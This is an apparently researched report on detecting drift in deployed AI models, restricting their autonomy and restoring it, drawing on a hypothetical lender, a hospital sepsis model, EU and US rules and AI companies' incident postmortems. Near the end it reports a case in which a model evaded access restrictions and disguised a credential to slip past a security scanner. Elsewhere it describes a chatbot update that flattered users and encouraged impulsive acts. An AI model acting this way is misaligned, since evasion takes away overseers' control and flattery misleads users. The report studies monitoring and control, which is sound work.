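| Weeks from first Covid-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
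|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Monitoring the daily number of alerts would have missed the start of the change, because that number was slightly below normal in the week after the first case. The share of patients with an alert had already risen that week by about four standard errors, based on one day's patients across all 24 hospitals. A single hospital would have needed longer to detect the rise.

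The two publications explain the alerts differently. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Accurate alerts could therefore also have become more common.

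Cancelled operations can't fully explain the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would amount to only 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The extra alerts must have come from newly admitted patients, existing patients who had become sicker, or a change in how the model scored them. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their data don't show which of these was responsible.

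Neither publication reports what happened to patients while the alerts were off. Turning them off may have given overworked nurses time for better care, or it may have delayed treatment for some people with sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues say the committee decommissioned the model, whereas Wong and colleagues describe a pause, and neither group reports whether the alerts returned.

### Whether the fallback is better

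Michigan's fallback was ordinary care without the alerts. Losing them may have done little harm, because an earlier evaluation suggests that the model added little even in normal times. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, Michigan researchers studied nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already noticed.

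Other sepsis alerts seem more useful. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (confidence interval 9% to 29%). The systems were used in emergency departments and the result isn't specific to Epic's model, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of Michigan's decision. Still, it shows why a hospital can't assume that turning off a warning system is the cautious choice.

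A model that has drifted can still be useful. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more of every 11 with sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of every 89 without sepsis. Turning the model off would avoid those extra mistakes but also lose its correct warnings.

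For the lender, the comparison comes down to

H = n × (e_model − e_fallback) × L

where n is the number of cases that move to the fallback each day, the two e's are error rates on those cases, and L is the average cost of an error. Suppose the drifted model gets 15% of 400 cases wrong and staff get 10% wrong. Moving those cases to staff then prevents 20 errors a day. If staff hurry and their error rate rises to 16%, the restriction adds four errors a day, and H is negative. The lender should therefore measure its staff's accuracy at the pace that a restriction would require, not at their usual pace.

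Direct evidence about accuracy under such pressure is scarce. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee and co-wrote both publications, says that nurses found the number of alerts untenable, but that the study didn't quantify alert fatigue. Responding to alerts can be discouraging even without drift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one from a model with an AUROC of 0.86, because only 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis.

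Staff who still see the suspect model's recommendations may copy its mistakes. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites research on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Preliminary studies suggested that the software helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they did worse with it. A lender that keeps showing staff the model's recommendations could therefore get worse decisions than its staff would make alone.

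Staff can also lose the skill the lender relies on. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The lender can keep its reviewers in practice by giving them some ordinary applications every week without the model's answer. If it draws these at random, they can also serve as the audit sample.

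### Stopping midway and false triggers

An abrupt stop can do harm that neither the model nor the fallback would have done. Suppose the lender's agent has told an applicant that her loan is approved, and a restriction then blocks the payment on the day she is due to buy a car. She may lose her deposit even though her application was sound. The lender should identify the points where its system can stop safely, such as before it sends an approval, and let cases past such a point finish under a person's supervision.

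Automatic restriction also gives outsiders a way to disable the system. On the three-sigma chart described earlier, about 80 applications sure to be rejected, submitted in one day, would pull the approval rate below the lower limit. A competitor might do this to slow the lender down, and a fraudster might do it because overworked staff are easier to deceive. A weak fallback makes such attacks more attractive. For example, if a failed check on payroll data makes the lender switch to a rule that ignores income, applicants with low incomes gain from corrupting that data.

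The lender can make this harder by confirming each applicant's identity before the monitor counts the application, and by requiring two signals that one person couldn't easily manipulate together. It can also keep the exact thresholds and fallback rules secret. These measures all slow the response to real drift somewhat, so they are better suited to expensive restrictions.

### Whether an alarm should act by itself

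One argument for having an alarm only start an investigation is that responding automatically to a false alarm can be costly. Timans and colleagues give the examples of halting a production line and switching to refusing loans by default, and conclude that false alarms must be limited. An alarm also doesn't identify its cause, so the system may automatically switch to the wrong fallback.

The case for immediate restriction is that people respond too slowly. Wang and colleagues, who designed MI9, criticize current monitoring tools for offering "reactive observation rather than proactive intervention". An agent can complete a harmful sequence of actions before anyone reads the alert. Even at Michigan, where nurses saw the alerts every shift, the decision came weeks after the first Covid-19 patient.

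But Wang and colleagues also write that halting legitimate work by mistake is often worse than missing an occasional violation. They give no data for this claim, and it can't be true of every violation, but it explains why their design starts with mild restrictions.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much harm occurs before a person can respond. When p is 72%, the lender loses about $21,900 for each day it delays the milder restriction. Waiting over a two-day weekend costs about $44,000, while waiting two hours for someone on call costs about $1,800. An on-call rota would therefore provide most of the benefit of automatic restriction for the credit model, and the person on call could use the two hours to check for a broken feed. When p is 14%, restriction costs the lender more than it saves, so acting faster increases its loss.

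The argument for automatic action is much stronger when an agent can send money or private documents. Two hours may be too long to wait in that case, and removing one permission does little harm if the alarm is false. The lender should automate such restrictions and leave more harmful ones, such as stopping all lending, to a person who can be reached at any hour.

### Legal and supervisory duties

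Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it "in a safe state". High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness. The overseers must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The article doesn't require the system to restrict itself when a drift alarm goes off.

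Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it and to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

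The risk in question is to health, safety or fundamental rights. A rise in defaults that only costs the lender money would probably not qualify, but a drop in group B's approvals might. The article sets no probability at which a deployer has "reason to consider" that such a risk exists, so the lender can't tell from the text whether an alarm with a 14% chance of being real is enough. It also refers to suspending use, not to reducing autonomy, so it is debatable whether the lender could comply by having staff approve every decision.

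Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial-services law. This exception mentions only the monitoring duty, so a cautious lender should assume that the duty to suspend still applies.

Article 72 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it. It requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). A lender that builds its own model would be both provider and deployer, so it would have both sets of duties.

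None of these high-risk duties applies to the lender yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, don't change Articles 14 and 26. They add Article 4a, which allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect bias and they follow the article's safeguards. This could help a lender that can't currently measure approval gaps between ethnic groups, though the article doesn't require it to look for them.

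The Act may be harder to satisfy for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Their paper is a legal analysis, not a ruling, and it predates the amendments. Because the conclusion concerns untraceable drift, the lender has a further reason to log its agent's actions and versions.

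In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations establish ways to override, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and that they make particular people responsible for doing so. It also recommends post-deployment monitoring plans that cover appeals, incident response and recovery, but it sets no threshold for drift.

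In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk for American banks (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). They told banks to check whether changes in clients or market conditions required adjusting or replacing a model, and to give control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. A bank should confirm which guidance its supervisor now applies before relying on the 2011 text.

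The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software, but not all of it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic's sepsis tool didn't have to pass FDA review before hospitals used it, and that no formal system monitored its safety across sites. This was the situation in the years around the Michigan decision and may not reflect FDA policy today, but it helps explain why the effect on patients is still unknown. For software that the FDA does regulate as a medical device, a 2022 law lets the agency approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then update a drifting model within that plan without a new application, but the hospital still needs its own rule for who may turn the model off in the meantime.

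## Finding the cause and restoring autonomy

After restricting the model, the lender's staff have to find what caused the alarm, fix it, and confirm that the model can safely decide alone again. The statistical methods for this are well founded. Evidence on how investigations go in practice comes mainly from AI companies' accounts of their own faults. These accounts are detailed but cover only the faults the companies chose to publish.

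### The order of the investigation

It makes sense to start with checks that take minutes and end with those that need loan outcomes, since an early finding can make the later checks unnecessary:

1. Repeat the measurement on cases that arrived after the alarm.
2. Check the data feeds and the definition of the measure.
3. List every change to the model, its settings, its instructions and the software around it.
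4. Find out which cases the change affects.
5. Compare outcomes among similar cases, to separate covariate shift from concept drift.

The first check needs new data because the day that triggered the alarm may have been unusual by chance. Suppose the approval rate falls from 60% to 55% one day. The next day's rate should be near 60% if the fall was chance and near 55% if it was real. With 1,000 decisions that day, treating fewer than 575 approvals as confirmation of a real fall gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time in either case.

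A change in how a metric is defined can look like drift. If a revised report includes 91 withdrawn applications a day that earlier reports left out, the approval rate falls from 60% (600/1,000) to 55% (600/1,091), even though the model's decisions have not changed.

The third check depends on good records. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning an agent's configuration after every edit and on a regular schedule, and recording the provider, the model version, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (a short code that changes if the text changes). But providers can also alter a service without telling anyone. Infobae's report *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) describes hidden limits that Anthropic placed on some requests about language-model research when it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic removed them after two days, on 10 June 2026,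 and admitted that it should have told users. A customer's configuration records would have shown no change, so investigators should also rerun their fixed test prompts.

Knowing which cases are affected often leads to the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and similar creatures more often. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of all other answers. This led investigators to a training reward that favoured metaphors about these creatures.

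Some investigations find only small causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which an OpenAI team tested possible explanations for complaints about its coding agent. The team found slightly worse results on older hardware, a decline when the agent repeatedly summarised long conversations, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It ruled out recent prompt changes and found no single large fault.

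### A fall in approvals with three possible causes

Suppose the lender's approval rate stays at 55%. Three explanations would each produce that figure:

- A payroll company that supplies incomes for 83 applicants a day starts to send monthly figures in the annual field, and the model refuses all 83. It would normally have approved 50 of them.
- An advertising campaign raises the share of applicants with short credit histories from 25% to 37.5%. The model approves 30% of these applicants and 70% of the others.
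- A software update makes the model's cut-off for estimated risk stricter.

| Observation | Broken payroll feed | Different applicants | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate when the current system decides stored baseline applications | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Recorded incomes compared with payslips | Wrong for 83 applicants a day | Match | Match |
| Approval rates among people with long and short histories | About 64% and 28% | 70% and 30% | Lower overall, after allowing for the mix |

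Rerunning 1,000 stored applications identifies the stricter cut-off. An unchanged model would repeat its original decision on each one, so chance can't explain any differences. The stricter cut-off would turn about 50 approvals into refusals. This test works only if the lender stored the inputs exactly as the model originally received them.

The lender can then check incomes against payslips to distinguish a broken feed from the effect of the campaign. If the feed is broken, 83 of each day's 450 refused applicants have a wrong income, so checking 20 refusals at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If the incomes are correct and approval rates within each kind of credit history haven't changed, the campaign is the likely cause. There may be more than one cause, so the lender should check that the causes it has found account for the whole fall.

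A frozen model makes the same decisions on the same inputs whatever borrowers later do, so concept drift can't explain a change in its decisions and has to be looked for in the outcomes. Suppose a lender's default rate has risen from 5% to 8%. Its five risk grades normally default at 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%, and each used to hold 20% of borrowers. They now hold 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%. At the old rates, this riskier mix would produce a default rate of 6.5%, so the mix explains half of the three-point rise. Higher default rates within the grades explain the other half, which suggests concept drift, although a change in something the lender doesn't record, such as job security, would look the same.

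### Choosing a remedy

| Finding | Remedy | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Repair | Corrects the income field and reconsiders the people it wrongly refused |
| Harmful update | Rollback | Returns to the earlier model, cut-off or instructions |
| Correct ranking but wrong risk estimates | Recalibration | Adjusts the estimates and, if necessary, the cut-off |
| A new relation between applications and repayment | Retraining | Fits a new model to loans made since the change |
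| Harmless change in applicants | New baseline | Keeps the model and updates the expected approval rate |
| No version does better than the fallback | Retirement | Stops using the model |

Recalibration is enough if, as in the earlier example, higher borrowing costs raise every grade's default rate by 60% but leave the ranking correct. The lender can multiply the model's risk estimates by 1.6. With the original mix of grades, it could then refuse the riskiest grade, leaving 480 approvals a day and lowering the default rate from 8% to 5.6%.

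A new baseline is the easiest remedy to misuse because it stops the alarm whether or not the change was harmless. Before adopting one after the campaign, the lender should confirm that approved borrowers with short histories repay as often as the model predicts.

### Why automatic retraining can make things worse

Retraining on a schedule, or after every alarm, assumes that recent data are correct. Suppose the broken payroll feed records the wrong incomes for some applicants, and staff approve them after reading their payslips but don't correct the database. The training data will then contain many reliable borrowers who appear to earn $3,000 a year when they earn $3,000 a month. A model retrained on these data could learn that it is safe to lend to people with very low incomes.

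Recent data may also include too few examples from after the change. When the first week of affected loans shows a default rate of 8%, the lender's latest year of completed outcomes still includes 51 weeks at 5%. A model retrained on that year would predict an average default rate of about 5.1%.

If each retraining also replaces the baseline, drift can become part of the baseline, as it can with a rolling baseline. If the lender tolerates a two-point fall and each new version approves 1.5 points fewer applicants, the approval rate falls from 60% to 51% over six versions without an alarm. The lender can prevent this by comparing every version with both the original and the latest baseline, and by keeping its 7% limit on defaults fixed.

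A model can also be trained on its own output. In the goblin case, OpenAI found that training had rewarded answers that mentioned the creatures, and that later training reused such answers as examples, which made the habit stronger. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit. A lender that trained its agent on the agent's own past summaries could reinforce a misreading of payslips in the same way.

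Software can safely prepare a retrained candidate, provided that releasing it requires a separate decision based on data the candidate hasn't learned from.

### Faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models. One sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes discarded the most probable next token. A workaround had hidden this last fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

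The routing fault first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic writes that its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. An average over all requests is also a weak test for a fault that affects few of them. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 70% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that drop with 80% power would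 take about 220,000 requests. On the affected servers alone, about 20 requests would be enough.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that affected far more users at once. The update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

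The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this problem because it judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added as a training reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the trial will count that as an improvement.

Anthropic had another set of faults in 2026, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter messages. The table gives the dates for all seven faults.

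| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback began | Days | Why it was hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Few requests affected at first |
| Wrong characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | No release test for unexpected characters |
| Discarded tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 September, and 12 September for another model | 10 to 18 | Occurred only in certain configurations |
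| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 | No release test for sycophancy |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Internal tests showed only a slight loss |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Occurred only in sessions resumed after an hour |
| Shorter messages in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Evaluations covered too little |

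Finding the cause of the deleted reasoning took over a week, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered with attempts to reproduce the bug. To find the faulty instruction, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The lender could use the same method if its agent got worse after several edits to its instructions.

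Users can sometimes detect such changes from their own logs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her findings resembled the symptoms Anthropic described, though Anthropic's account doesn't verify all her findings.

Both companies changed how they test releases. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad tests on every change to the system prompt and release risky changes gradually. OpenAI added sycophancy tests and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. None of the accounts shows how well these changes have worked.

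### Testing for recovery

A restricted model no longer makes all the decisions that the lender used to measure its performance. If staff decide the 400 riskiest applications, their judgement may bring the default rate back to 5% even though the model would still fail on its own.

Silent parallel running avoids part of this problem. The repaired model scores every application, and the system records what it would have decided without acting on the result or showing it to staff. This reveals crashes, unusual approval rates and disagreements with staff, but when staff refuse an application the model would have approved, nobody learns whether the applicant would have defaulted. Suppose the model would approve 240 of the 400 applications, and staff approve 190 of those and refuse the other 50. If 15 of the 190 default, the model's default rate on all 240 could be anywhere from 6% to 27%, depending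 on how many of the 50 would have defaulted.

Random audits show sooner whether the repair has fixed errors that staff can recognise. If staff agree with 90% of the repaired model's decisions, about 280 reviews can establish with 80% power that agreement is above 85%. This is slightly more than the audit sample needed to detect a five-percentage-point fall in agreement. At 36 reviews a day, it takes eight days.

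The lender can then return autonomy in stages, starting with a random tenth of applications. The selection has to be random because the model would look safe on easy cases. The null hypothesis is now that the model is still unacceptable, so the lender needs evidence that the model's default rate is below 7%. If the true rate is back to 5%, the sample-size formula for audits gives about 910 loans for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

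The lender would restore more autonomy if no more than 50 of the 910 borrowers defaulted. A tenth of applications yields about 60 approvals a day, so the sample takes 15 days to collect and another 90 days to mature. Only about ten of those daily approvals would come from Group B, so testing its default rate separately would take nearly three months of lending, followed by the 90-day wait. The lender could use audits and missed first payments to move through the early stages, and require the default test before returning full autonomy.

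The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence of recovery. With 420 loans a week, an ordinary test for a default rate above 5% would raise no alarm in about 23% of weeks even if the rate were still 8%. A monitor also raises no alarm if the model is making no decisions. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that fixes for the first set of faults were in place, but it kept the incident open for five more days of monitoring.

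The tests should also cover measures that weren't part of the original problem. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an October 2026 update to the model behind ChatGPT's free version that made its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. It still made fewer factual errors than the model from August, so whether the update counts as an improvement depends partly on which earlier version it is compared with.

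### Who may restore autonomy

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an asymmetry like RiskGate's for agents that turn repeated tasks into scripts, which then handle matching requests without further reasoning. A drift detector, a failed check or a person can withdraw work from a script at any time without authorisation. A person must approve each increase in a script's autonomy, and the agent never sets its own autonomy.

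Before a new version is promoted, software confirms that the fallback version still runs. The new version first runs alongside the existing one without its outputs being used, then handles some live requests to test whether it is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. A person reviews the differences between the two before deciding whether to promote it. At the lender, an alarm could therefore restrict the credit model on a Friday night, but restoring it would require a person's decision, even after a week of good figures.

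This asymmetry is harder to justify when restricting a system itself causes harm, as when a hospital loses useful warnings. In such cases, staff need a quick way to reach someone with the power to restore the system. Approval can also become a formality. Weber and Taneja propose tracking how long reviewers take, how often they open the evidence and how often they refuse. If reviewers approve within seconds and refuse nothing for a quarter, the system no longer admits new scripts without supervision.

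They propose this governance arrangement but do not test it. Their experiments concern the scripts and reveal a weakness in one of the automatic checks, which compares the sequence of an agent's actions with earlier runs. In a test on difficult database questions, this check would have missed 11 of the 13 wrong answers, mostly because the script had taken the right steps with the wrong values. A similar check on the lender's agent would pass a file in which the agent had opened the right payslip but copied the wrong income.

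OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which people decided to restrict access to a model and later to partly restore it. The company was using the model internally, and it could work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions on its access to the outside world, and in one case it split up and disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Staff paused access to the model. No drift alarm triggered the pause, and existing evaluations hadn't captured the behaviour.

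OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session by itself, but the user decides whether to continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

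OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It acknowledges that the replay was imperfect, because the model doesn't always repeat the same action and engineers couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly. OpenAI also doesn't say how many actions it replayed or caught, so outsiders can't calculate how often the safeguards might still fail.
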